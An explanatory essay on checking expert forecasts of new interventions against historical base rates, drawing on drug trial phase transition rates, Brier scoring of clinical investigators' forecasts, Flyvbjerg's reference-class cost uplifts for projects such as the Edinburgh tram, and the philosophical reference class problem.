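# Using historical success rates to check expert forecasts of new interventions

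## What a base rate check is

A base rate check tests a forecast about a new intervention, such as a drug, a vaccine or a public programme, against the record of similar past interventions. The base rate is the share of those past cases in which the predicted event happened. Whoever runs the check compares that share with the expert's number and asks the expert to explain the difference.

Suppose a company's drug is about to enter phase II trials, the first trials meant mainly to test whether a drug works in patients. The team gives it a 70% chance of passing. About 29% of programmes that enter phase II go on to phase III, so the team is claiming that its drug is more than twice as likely to pass as a typical drug at that stage.

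The team could still be right despite that gap, because an average of 29% can hide large differences between drugs. Suppose 100 programmes enter phase II, of which 20 are strong candidates with a 70% chance of passing and the other 80 have a chance of about 19%. The strong group would produce 14 passes and the rest 15, which makes 29 in all. The team's drug may belong to the strong group. The trial's result will not settle whether the forecast was right, since a drug with a true 70% chance still fails three times in ten.

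The team needs a reason for the gap, and many of the usual reasons are too weak. A clean phase I trial and good results in animals are not enough, because most drugs that enter phase II have those, including most of the ones that go no further. A useful reason is something that the other drugs lacked. It also helps to check that both numbers refer to the same event. The team may mean that the trial will meet its main goal, while the 29% counts programmes that moved on to the next phase. These can differ because companies sometimes drop a drug for commercial reasons after a good trial.

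### The curriculum committee

The best-known example of such a check involves a school textbook. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. The team included teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum development expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

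Kahneman then asked Fox about other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* reports that he told Fox to picture those teams at the stage their own had reached. A team that has lasted a year is a fairer comparison than one on its first day. Fox answered that about 40% of the teams had never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average.

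Fox's own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. He had known the record but had not thought to use it. The group talked for a few minutes and then carried on as before. The book took eight more years. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named these two ways of forecasting the inside view and the outside view. The inside view uses the details of the case at hand, here the chapters already written and the pace so far. The outside view uses the outcomes of a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate. In a 2023 interview quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman pointed out that one person, Fox, had held both views of the same problem.

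The story is an illustration and is weak evidence on its own. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman concedes that this was not a scientific survey. He also calls the close match between Fox's range and the eight-year result a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class puts a forecast in roughly the right region and can show when an inside view is far outside that region.

### Why people neglect the record

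Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explain the neglect by separating two types of information. Singular information describes the particular case, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. They argue that people rely more on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

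One result is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take or what it will cost, even when people remember their earlier projects running late. Wishful thinking explains some of it. But Kahneman and Tversky note that the error often appears even when people are penalized for underestimating, so they also look for causes in how people reason.

Part of the problem is that many small risks add up to a large one. Suppose a building project could be delayed by any of ten independent problems, such as late materials, a strike or bad weather, and each has a 5% chance of occurring. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one occurs. Someone who considers the problems one at a time sees that each is unlikely and can miss the combined risk. People who sense the danger often add a safety margin, but they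 start from their original estimate and rarely adjust it enough.

The more a person knows about a case and the more involved they are in it, the more unusual it seems and the less relevant other cases look. If that is right, the scientists who know a new drug best are especially likely to overlook what happened to other drugs. The wording of the question also affects whether experts consider past cases. An expert asked what a product will cost to develop tends to add up the costs of its components, but thinks of earlier overruns when asked by what percentage the project will exceed its budget.

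Some forecasts are too high because forecasters knowingly overstate benefits and understate costs to win funding. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, a study of large transport projects, calls this strategic misrepresentation and distinguishes it from optimism. He expects misrepresentation to explain more of the overestimation, and optimism less, as political and organisational pressure rises. Someone checking a forecast from outside often cannot tell which of the two inflated it. The record of past outcomes is useful either way, because it does not depend on the forecaster's judgment or honesty.

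The full procedure for using that record is reference-class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg sets out in three steps. In plain words:

1. Find a group of past projects like the new one. The group has to be large enough for its statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
2. Find out how those projects ended. For a yes-or-no question this gives a single share, and for time or cost it gives a spread of results.
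3. Place the new project within those results, by asking whether it looks typical of the group, better or worse.

A base rate check follows the same steps but keeps the expert's forecast and uses the record to question it. Neither method guarantees a good answer. Kahneman and Tversky promise only some protection against completely unrealistic predictions, and they say that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their corrective procedure. They also accept that some questions have almost no record to draw on, such as when someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg adds that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent.

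### What each stage of drug testing tests

Drug development suits this kind of check because new drugs generally pass through the same stages, and someone records whether each one moved on.

In phase I, researchers give the drug to people for the first time. They raise the dose, watch for side effects and measure how the body processes the drug. The US regulation on drug trials, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, describes groups of about 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. For cancer drugs, the participants are patients with the relevant cancer, according to *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase I can give early hints that a drug works, but it mostly tests safety and dose, so passing it is weak evidence that the drug will make patients better.

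In phase II, researchers start to test that directly. They give the drug to people who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred, and in most cases compare them with a control group. They look for an effect on a particular indication (the disease or use for which the company wants approval) and for common short-term side effects. These trials last from several months to two years. According to the FDA guide, they are not large enough to show whether the drug will be beneficial. Passing phase II therefore means the results justified a bigger trial, which takes less evidence than showing that the drug works.

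Phase III is that bigger trial, with several hundred to several thousand patients over one to four years. It is meant to establish how the benefits compare with the risks. Because it is larger and longer, it also reveals rarer side effects that the earlier trials could have missed.

The company then applies for approval and submits everything from the animal studies onwards. Once the application is complete, reviewers take 6 to 10 months to decide, according to FDA's *Step 4*, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. No drug is free of side effects, so the FDA considers a drug "safe" if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Reviewers may reject an application because of an unexpected safety problem or weak evidence that the drug works. They may also reject it for manufacturing faults, so a drug that works can still fail at this point.

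Trial phases can overlap, and regulators approve some drugs for serious illnesses early. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug Gleevec based on three large phase II studies, under a scheme that accepts laboratory signs likely to predict a benefit.

So a forecast of "70%" is incomplete until the team says whether it means passing phase II or reaching the market. The right comparison for passing phase II is the phase transition rate, the share of programmes in one phase that move on to the next. For reaching the market, it is the likelihood of approval, the probability that a drug at a given stage is eventually approved. The likelihood of approval is lower because drugs that pass phase II can still fail later.

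### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Once results are in, we can judge a forecaster on both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the drugs that an expert rates at 70% should pass. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to the cases that fail. The Brier score combines the two in one number. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so a lower score is better.

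Here is an invented example, in which an expert rates five drugs entering phase II.

| Drug | Forecast | Outcome | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | passed (1) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| B | 80% | failed (0) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| C | 70% | passed (1) | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| D | 60% | failed (0) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| E | 50% | failed (0) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.35, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.27. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

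The expert still ranked the drugs fairly well. There are six ways to pair a drug that passed with one that failed, and in every pair except C and B, the expert gave the higher forecast to the drug that passed. So the expert's discrimination is good but calibration is poor, since the forecasts average 70% and only 40% of the drugs passed. Lowering every forecast by 30 points would have given a score of 0.18, while forecasting 40% for all five drugs would have given 0.24. Both corrections need hindsight, but they show how much forecasts that are too high overall can worsen the score even when the ranking is good.

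A base rate check can suggest, before any results are in, that an expert's forecasts are too high overall. It doesn't show whether the expert has ranked the drugs well. Someone who forecasts the base rate for every drug will be well calibrated as long as the past is a good guide, but their forecasts won't help anyone choose between drugs.

Five cases are far too few to judge a forecaster. Someone who said 29% for each of these drugs would also have scored about 0.25, because two happened to pass when one or two were expected. Over a long run in which 29% of drugs pass, a forecaster who always says 29% would score about 0.21, and one who always says 70% would score about 0.37.

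Hoessly (2025) explains in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that forecasters get the best Brier score on average by stating the true probability, so exaggerating doesn't help. But the score, where lower is better, also depends heavily on the cases. If an event happens 10% of the time, a forecaster who knows nothing else and always says 10% scores 0.09, well below the 0.25 from always saying 50%. In one of Hoessly's simulations, forecasts that were 10 percentage points too high scored about 0.06, while perfect forecasts on a different set of cases scored about 0.17. Two forecasters can therefore be compared fairly only when both have judged the same cases, and a low score does not by itself establish good calibration.

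### Success, size of effect, time and cost

The Brier score applies to yes-or-no forecasts. People who fund a new treatment or programme also want to know how large its effect will be, how long it will take and how much it will cost. An intervention can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. For example, a drug may pass phase III with a much smaller benefit than its developers predicted. Kahneman's team finished its textbook very late, and the book had no effect on schools.

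For quantities like these, a forecaster gives a best guess and a range, and the reference class supplies a spread of past results. Calibration means that outcomes fall inside the ranges as often as the forecaster said they would. Usually they fall inside less often. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the true value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time, instead of about 2%.

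Much of the classic evidence that forecasters are too optimistic concerns time, cost and demand. Flyvbjerg found that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than planners had forecast and carried 51.4% fewer passengers. Those railways were all built, so the figures don't measure how often projects fail outright. A drug team that badly misjudges its schedule may still have a fair idea of whether the drug works. Researchers have to compare forecasts of success with what happened to find out whether experts overrate the chance of success.

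## How optimistic experts are, and whether historical rates do better

### Investigators forecasting their own trials

Researchers who run clinical trials tend to expect better results than they get. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, collected forecasts from 740 principal investigators, the researchers in charge of a trial, about how their own trials would turn out. From 2013 to 2017 the team searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, each month for new trials that had not started recruiting. They emailed one investigator per trial and asked for the probability of three events:

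- a statistically significant result in favour of the new treatment on the primary outcome, the main thing that the researchers set out to measure
- recruitment of all the patients they had planned for
- closure by the date that they had first given the register

By June 2019 the team had results for 104 of these trials. They could check recruitment for 281 and closing dates for 536.

| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened |
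|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| On-time closure | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% |

Investigators overestimated all three, and timing by far the most. Of the trials they gave a better than even chance of closing on time, only 14% did, hardly more than trials in general. However, a trial counted as a failure even if it closed a day late or recruited 99 of a planned 100 patients, and some investigators may have had a looser standard in mind.

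The experts' average Brier score for predicting a positive result was 0.25, which is what they would have scored by saying 50% for every trial. Their scores were worse for recruitment (0.38) and closing dates (0.52), where they would have done much better by saying 50% every time.

The expert who rated five invented drugs in the previous section had a poor Brier score but ranked five of the six pairs correctly. Statisticians call this share (0.83) the area under the curve, or AUC. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guesswork. The investigators' AUC for positive results was 0.76, so if we pick one trial that succeeded and one that did not, there is about a three in four chance that the successful trial's investigator gave the higher forecast. The AUC was lower for recruitment (0.64) and close to guesswork for closing dates (0.55). Each investigator forecast only one trial, so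 these figures describe investigators as a group and don't measure whether one scientist can rank several projects.

The forecasts of results are therefore worth keeping, but they need correcting. They were 16.3 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting 16.3 points from every forecast would have cut the Brier score by 0.163², or about 0.03, to roughly 0.22, which is better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The size of that correction was known only in hindsight, but a base rate offers a way to estimate it in advance.

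Many of the forecasts were also too extreme. About one investigator in five gave their trial at least a 90% chance of a positive result. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance if the treatment works as well as they assume. Benjamin and colleagues point out that even an investigator with realistic assumptions should rarely give such a trial more than an 80% chance.

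These results apply more to academics who test existing treatments than to a company with a new drug. Only 16.7% of the invited investigators replied. Their publication records were similar to those of a random sample of non-respondents, but only 12% of their trials with known results concerned cancer, compared with 43% of trials in the non-respondent sample. Of the 104 trials with known results, only 15 tested a drug that the FDA had not yet approved, and 81 had no commercial sponsor.

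Trials with positive results may also report sooner, which would make the investigators look more realistic here than they would if every result were in. On the other hand, the survey took at most five minutes, nobody paid them to be accurate, and nearly all their answers were multiples of five. They might have done better with more time and a reason to be careful.

### Experts judging other people's trials

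Investigators have a personal stake in their own trials, so it is worth checking whether experts without one are more realistic. Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues, in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, asked 137 cancer specialists to forecast five ongoing trials in their own field. The average forecast was 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded. As a group, then, the oncologists were slightly pessimistic. (Experts sometimes err much further in that direction, as many did about how soon COVID-19 vaccines would arrive.)

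But the oncologists could not tell which trials would succeed. Their AUC was 0.52, and their average Brier score was 0.29, which is better than the 0.33 from random numbers but worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Averaging their forecasts for each trial improved the Brier score to 0.25, because some individual errors cancelled out, but it did not improve how well the forecasts ranked the trials by likelihood of success.

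The investigators were too optimistic but ranked trials fairly well, while the oncologists were roughly right on average but could not rank them. The investigators may have ranked better because they knew more about their own trials. Their trials may also have been easier to tell apart, since they ranged from small early studies to large late ones and included diet supplements and behavioural programmes as well as drugs.

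Other cancer experts have done better. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma for *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*. These experts had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.21 to 0.22, and their stated probabilities were close to how often the trials succeeded. But the forecasts covered only 25 trials. Recruiting more experts does little to help, because they all judge the same few trials and one surprising result worsens nearly everyone's score. The gap between the two cancer studies could come largely from which trials the researchers happened to include.

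Indirect evidence also suggests that researchers are fairly realistic about late-stage trials. Kimmelman and London (2011), in *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials*, cite several analyses of randomized cancer trials in which the new treatment was about as likely to turn out better than the existing one as worse. They conclude that researchers and review committees, taken together, neither overestimate nor underestimate the benefits of new treatments at this stage. But these results reflect which trials researchers choose to run, and a researcher can choose an evenly balanced trial and still put its chances at 90%. Kimmelman and London were more worried about early trials, because nobody had systematically studied forecasts for these and only about 5% of the cancer products that entered trials were eventually licensed.

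Experts involved in a trial are not always more optimistic about it than outsiders. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020) asked 71 neurology experts to predict the results in the treatment and placebo groups of three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement). Some of the experts were co-investigators on the trials. These co-investigators were about as accurate as the outsiders and, according to Benjamin and colleagues' paper on investigators, no more optimistic about the treatments.

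Neither group did well. The experts' combined forecast was much worse than a noncommittal one for the stroke trial and about the same for the other two. Each expert also gave a range they were 95% sure would contain the actual result, but only 44% of the experts were right. With just three trials, the study is too small to rule out that co-investigators are usually more optimistic.

Cancer researchers were far too optimistic about a different question, whether published experiments on mice would replicate. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, surveyed 138 of them about six replication attempts. On average, respondents gave a replication a 75% chance of reaching statistical significance and a 50% chance of matching the original effect size. Five of the six attempts had reported results by the time of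 the paper, and none had succeeded on either measure.

Researchers were no better at predicting statistical significance in their own specialty. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.61 on experiments in their specialty and 0.52 on the others, although that difference could be chance. The more confident they were, the worse they scored. More highly cited researchers did somewhat better. Taylor Sells, a second-year graduate student at Yale, was one of the best forecasters in the survey. KCUR (2017) reported that her method was simply to start out sceptical of published results.

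That method was bound to do well here, because every experiment failed. Without any successes, we can detect optimism but can't tell whether anyone can pick out the sound experiments. A failed repeat also doesn't always mean that the original finding was wrong. Scientists judged two of the repeat studies uninterpretable, and the forecasters may have trusted the original results but underestimated how hard it is for another laboratory to copy the method.

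### Whether base rates score better

Experts can be too optimistic and still forecast better than historical rates, so we need to score both on the same cases. Benjamin and colleagues did this in their survey of investigators. For a positive result, they combined published phase transition rates into a base rate of 48.3%. For recruitment, they used 8,093 trials, of which 54.0% had reached their target, and for closing dates, they used 7,327 trials, of which 27.3% had closed on time. The oncologist study included a similar comparison.

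| Brier score (lower is better) | Experts | Always 50% | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators: positive result | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Investigators: full recruitment | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Investigators: on-time closure | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Oncologists: positive result | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The base rate predicted recruitment and closing dates much better than the investigators did, but only matched them on whether their treatments would work. (Its score of 0.25 in that row comes from forecasting 48.3% for every trial when 43.3% succeeded.) The investigators ranked trials fairly well but overestimated the chance of success, while the base rate was about right on average but gave every trial the same chance. These different strengths are a good reason to combine the two forecasts.

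The base rate for on-time closure was more accurate than the experts' forecasts, even though it was about twice as high as it should have been. It was probably too high because the researchers calculated it from trials that had already listed an actual closing date, which left out trials still running long after they should have ended. A rough base rate can be much more accurate than expert opinion when the experts are badly wrong, but anyone who uses one should check which cases are missing from it.

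In the oncologists' row, the algorithm that scored 0.19 must have used more than one overall success rate, presumably different rates for different kinds of trial. If 40% of trials succeed, giving every trial the same forecast can't score better than 0.24. The algorithm beat the oncologists on a small set of trials, so we can't tell how it would do on others.

The cancer researchers who forecast the mouse experiments could also have used a historical success rate. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman mention that scientists at the drug company Amgen had earlier failed to reproduce 89% of the preclinical cancer studies they tried. A forecaster who used the remaining 11% as a base rate would have had a Brier score of about 0.01 on statistical significance, compared with the researchers' average of 0.55. The real base rate may not be that low, and any low forecast would have scored well because all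 five experiments failed. Still, the Amgen figure should have cast doubt on a forecast of 75%.

These comparisons used the base rate instead of the expert's forecast. The evidence is mixed on whether experts improve their own forecasts after seeing the historical record. Flyvbjerg recounts an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the other students in their subject. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores. Their expectations were 20% lower, still too high but closer to what is possible.

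Forecasters of a policy trial were less responsive to past results. Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023) describes an experiment in which PhD students, academics and policy practitioners predicted the size of a policy's effect. The researchers told a random subset that a pilot had found no effect. The forecasts were too optimistic overall, and hearing about the pilot did not change them. Self-described experts in the area were especially resistant to the news. Some may have reasonably discounted the pilot, since pilots are often too small to detect a real effect, but we would still expect knowing about it to lower forecasts slightly.

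Doussau and colleagues tested training by randomly assigning half of their cancer specialists to practise on five completed trials and see how accurate they had been. The two halves then did equally well on new trials. These specialists were already well calibrated, so the training had little optimism to remove, and five trials is not much practice. We can't tell from this result whether training would help people who are as far off as the investigators were about closing dates.

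Some experts take little notice of historical success rates, so it may be safer to adjust their forecasts by a fixed rule than to hope the experts will do it. Planners of public works have tried such a rule.

### Cost uplifts for public projects

A cost uplift is a percentage that planners add to a project's estimated cost because similar projects have cost more than expected. The UK government has used uplifts for transport projects since 2004. The less risk of going over budget a funder will accept, the larger the uplift. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) gives a road uplift of 15% for a funder who accepts a 50% risk and 32% for one who accepts only a 20% risk. The rail uplifts at the same risk levels are 40% and 57%, because rail projects have overrun by more.

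They describe a planned tram line in Edinburgh as the first practical use of the method. In 2004 the promoters of Line 2 estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for unforeseen costs and optimism, which made about £319 million. Independent reviewers then applied the uplifts from a reference class of 46 rail projects:

- £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million, with a 50% risk of going over budget
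- £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million, with a 20% risk

The promoters' figure was therefore too low even for a funder who was willing to take an even chance of an overrun.

The tram cost much more than its budget, and a public inquiry followed. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) put the overrun at 52% after inflation. The 40% uplift would not have covered this, but the more cautious 57% uplift would have. The comparison is rough, because the 52% refers to the whole tram project and the 2004 review covered one line. One project exceeding the 40% uplift is no evidence against the method, because that uplift carries a 50% risk, so about half of all projects should exceed it.

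Edinburgh is more useful as an example of how planners can remove a correction. By 2005 the planners had classed the tram as a standard civil engineering project. In the study they relied on, that category contained only three projects, all roads. They also cut the uplift from 44% to 24%, arguing that they were making progress in managing 237 identified risks. In 2006 they dropped the separate uplift.

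The final business case of 2007 included a 15% allowance for risk, which the planners had worked out from their own list of things that could go wrong. They believed there was only a 10% chance of exceeding it. The record of past rail projects suggested that they needed an allowance of about 70% to keep the chance that low.

The planners justified the change by saying that their allowance was more cautious than the official formula, which added 6% of the total project cost to the average estimated cost of the listed risks. When Flyvbjerg and Budzier redid the calculation for both phases of the project, the formula gave £72.6 million (£38.6 million plus £34.0 million), while the planners had allowed £51.6 million. The planners also expected their contracts to pass much of the risk to the builders, though nobody had yet tested this. At each step, they used their own judgment about the project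 in place of the record of other projects.

The official guidance was partly to blame. It allowed the uplift for a light rail project to fall from 40% to 6% as the design progressed, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier argue that the data do not support a figure that low. They also considered the tram's risk management typical of similar projects at the time. Flyvbjerg helped develop the UK uplifts, so he is not a neutral judge of what went wrong. But a 15% allowance is so far below the 70% suggested by past rail projects that the conclusion depends little on who is judging.

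*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) at first appears to be a stronger test of the method. The researchers had early cost estimates and final costs for 18 road projects. They left out one project at a time, calculated uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether these would have covered the missing project's overrun. The uplift for a 50% risk of overrun was enough in 9 of the 18 cases, and the uplift for a 20% risk was enough in 14. Both results are close to the expected rates of 50% and 80%, and the researchers conclude that the reference class is robust.

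However, almost any 18 projects would have produced these counts. If we line the projects up from the smallest overrun to the largest, each of the nine smallest is below the middle value of the other 17, and each of the nine largest is above it. The count is therefore always nine, whatever the size of the overruns. For the same reason, the more cautious uplift always covers about 14. The test confirms that the team did the sums correctly, but it doesn't show whether old projects are a good guide to new ones. A better test would calculate the uplifts from earlier projects and apply them to later ones.

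In the Hong Kong data, cost estimates became more accurate over time, and the researchers left out projects from before 1993, when the government changed how it assessed risk. If estimates keep improving, an uplift based on past projects will be too large. This may have happened in Britain, where a transport official told the researchers in 2012 that projects were staying under control and that the uplifts now looked too high. That is only an anecdote, and it is easier to stay within a budget that already includes an uplift, so fewer overruns do not by themselves mean that forecasts have become more accurate. Managers may also spend the extra money in a generous budget simply because they have it.

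### Sincere optimism and strategic overstatement

A funder who wants to stop the next estimate from being too low needs to know whether the planners believed the last one. Planners who are sincerely optimistic may improve if they see the record and get regular feedback, but those who overstate a project's prospects to win funding already know the prospects are worse than they claim, and will stop only if overstating them no longer helps win funding.

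A third possible explanation is honest technical mistakes, such as poor data or a bad model. Flyvbjerg argues that these can't explain the pattern in transport, because they should fall on both sides of the truth and shrink as methods improve. Cost forecasts were too low on average and did not become more accurate over 70 years. This points to a bias, but either sincere optimism or strategic overstatement would produce it.

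One way to separate sincere optimism from deliberate exaggeration is to look at people who gain nothing by misleading anyone. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo cite a study of psychology students who predicted when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% finished late. Small business owners also have little reason to fool themselves, since most of the money at risk is their own, yet a third were certain of success when more than 80% of such businesses fail. These examples suggest that sincere optimism can be large. The cancer researchers who forecast the mouse experiments fit this pattern too, because a high forecast would not have won them funding.

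Another way to test whether forecasting errors are sincere is to compare forecasts made with similar incentives but different amounts of experience. Companies that build chemical plants want approval for routine plants as much as for the first plant of a new type, but they forecast the routine ones more accurately. In a sample of 44 first-of-a-kind plants, the final cost was on average more than twice the original estimate. The difference suggests that people make larger sincere errors when they have had less chance to learn.

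We can detect strategic overstatement by comparing similar tasks with different incentives. Rail projects usually compete for limited national funding, so promoters gain by making theirs look good. Road money typically arrives as a block grant, and individual roads compete less. If promoters shade their forecasts to win funding, rail forecasts should be worse than road forecasts. Rail costs did exceed forecasts by more than twice as much as road costs, and forecasters greatly overestimated rail passenger numbers but not road traffic.

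The comparison is imperfect because governments build more roads than railways and planners have had more practice with them. But there is also direct testimony that some forecasts are deliberately slanted. In a study of 234 projects, people named this as a main cause of error for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. One British planner told interviewers that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Such admissions are strong evidence that some overstatement is deliberate, but they don't show how common it is, since people have reasons to keep quiet about it.

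Sometimes both causes affect the same project. The Sydney Opera House was initially budgeted at 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million. Kim Utzon, the architect's son, told Flyvbjerg that politicians had published only an eighth of the real budget to win approval. If that is right, the cost roughly doubled for ordinary reasons, and the rest of the overrun came from understating the budget. Utzon was speaking on behalf of his father, who had taken the blame, so his account is not neutral. But it shows why treating a published forecast as what the planners expected can be misleading.

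The evidence does not settle whether clinical investigators believe their own optimistic forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted to project confidence in their trials while privately having doubts. But investigators have less reason to exaggerate in a research survey than in a grant application, because no funding is at stake. Their forecasts were also most inflated for closing dates, and people often make the same error when they have no one to impress. Sincere optimism is therefore the more likely explanation for much of the gap between forecasts and results. Some of the gap could arise without any bias in the individual estimates, because researchers tend to run the trials that look best beforehand. A more direct test would be to ask the same investigators for a private forecast, pay them for accuracy, and compare their answers with what they had told their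 funders.

Where overstatement is deliberate, the remedy is to make promoters share the cost of overruns, so that they have less to gain from a low estimate. Under one British proposal, local authorities would pay at least 10% of the cost of a transport project, or 25% for light rail. They would also pay at least half of any cost increase up to an agreed allowance, and all of any increase beyond it.

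A base rate protects less against either kind of error if the promoter can choose which past projects it is based on. In Edinburgh, the planners compared a tram with three roads, which made the tram look safer even if they acted in good faith. Someone with no stake in the project should choose the comparison or at least review it.

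## Choosing the comparable cases

Even a reviewer with no stake in a project has to decide which past cases are comparable, and that decision can change the base rate a lot. *Multitudinous outside views*, by the experienced forecaster David Manheim, uses the example of estimating how likely the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, then aged 37, was to stay alive. North Korean men live to 68 on average, so he seems to have decades left. But although his grandfather lived to 82 and his father to 70, his brother died at 46. We could also compare him with dictators of small countries, or with dictators of small nuclear powers who know that rebels killed Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up Libya's nuclear programme, a group that fits Kim best but has no other members.

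### The reference class problem

A drug entering phase II may be a cancer drug, a pill and the product of a small company all at once, and each kind of drug may have a different success rate. All of these descriptions are true, so we can't choose a rate by logic alone. This is the reference class problem, a name that comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. By that rule, we should compare a cancer drug with other cancer drugs rather than with all drugs, provided we have enough records of cancer drugs.

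The rule gives no answer when a drug belongs to two classes and neither contains the other. Suppose phase II pass rates are 29% for all drugs, 40% for drugs aimed at a gene known to cause the disease, and 35% for drugs that regulators have already approved for another disease. Our drug belongs to both of the smaller groups, and nobody has recorded the pass rate for drugs that do. Many philosophers have followed Reichenbach in holding that we can't draw any conclusion in such a case. Paul Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* that we can often draw a reasonable and informative one.

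A common way to combine the two rates is to use odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. The odds are 0.41 for all drugs, 0.67 for the gene-targeted drugs and 0.54 for the previously approved ones. Targeting the gene multiplies the odds by 1.63, and earlier approval multiplies them by 1.32. If the two features are unrelated, both among drugs that pass and among drugs that fail, the odds for a drug with both are 0.41 × 1.63 × 1.32, or 0.88. That is a chance of about 47%, which is higher than either group's rate. But if the two features usually occur together, this calculation counts much of the advantage twice, and the true figure might be nearer 40%.

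In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every account of probability faces this problem, not just those that define probability as a frequency. People who treat a probability as a personal degree of belief, for example, can give a drug a 70% chance of success without naming any class. Hájek replies that if any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, the theory gives no guidance on what to believe about the drug. If beliefs must fit the evidence, the theory has to specify which past frequencies they should fit, which raises the same problem.

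Some people treat probability as a physical tendency, like a coin's tendency to land heads. They still have to specify what kind of set-up has the tendency, and the same drug trial fits many descriptions. Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to some description. The chance that a drug passes, given that it is a cancer drug, may have a definite value, but we still have to decide whether to act on that value.

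Which cases we treat as comparable depends on what we think causes success. We group drugs by disease rather than by the month their trials began because the disease plausibly affects the result. Manheim points out that the outside view then starts to look like another inside view. This is partly true, but it is easier to be honest about which features matter than about one drug's chances. We can choose the features before we see any results, and others can check whether those features made a difference in the past.

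### Breadth against similarity

A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples. Suppose six earlier drugs worked in the same way as the new drug against the same disease, and two passed phase II. In a broader class of 1,000 drugs, 290 passed.

| Class | Passed | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close cases | 2 of 6 | 33% | 4% to 78% |
| Looser class | 290 of 1,000 | 29% | 26% to 32% |
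| Partly pooled estimate | – | 30% | 14% to 49% |

The range shows roughly which underlying rates are compatible with the results. If just one of the six close drugs had turned out differently, their rate would have been 17% or 50%. One different result in the looser class would have changed its rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. But the looser class's range of 26% to 32% can make us overconfident, because it covers only uncertainty about the class average and not the possibility that drugs like ours do better or worse than average.

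The partly pooled estimate uses both classes. A guide from Stan, a program for statistical modelling, describes three ways of treating several groups. Complete pooling assumes that all the groups have the same success rate, no pooling treats them as unrelated, and partial pooling uses the data to estimate how similar they are. A simple version of partial pooling treats the looser class as a small number of extra cases. Here it counts as 20 cases, of which 29%, or 5.8, passed. Adding the six close drugs, two of which passed, gives 7.8 passes out of 26, or 30%.

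The figure of 20 is an assumption, equivalent to supposing that the true success rates of small groups of drugs typically differ from the overall average by about 10 percentage points. If they differ by more, the looser class should count as fewer cases. With data on many small groups, we could estimate the figure instead of guessing it.

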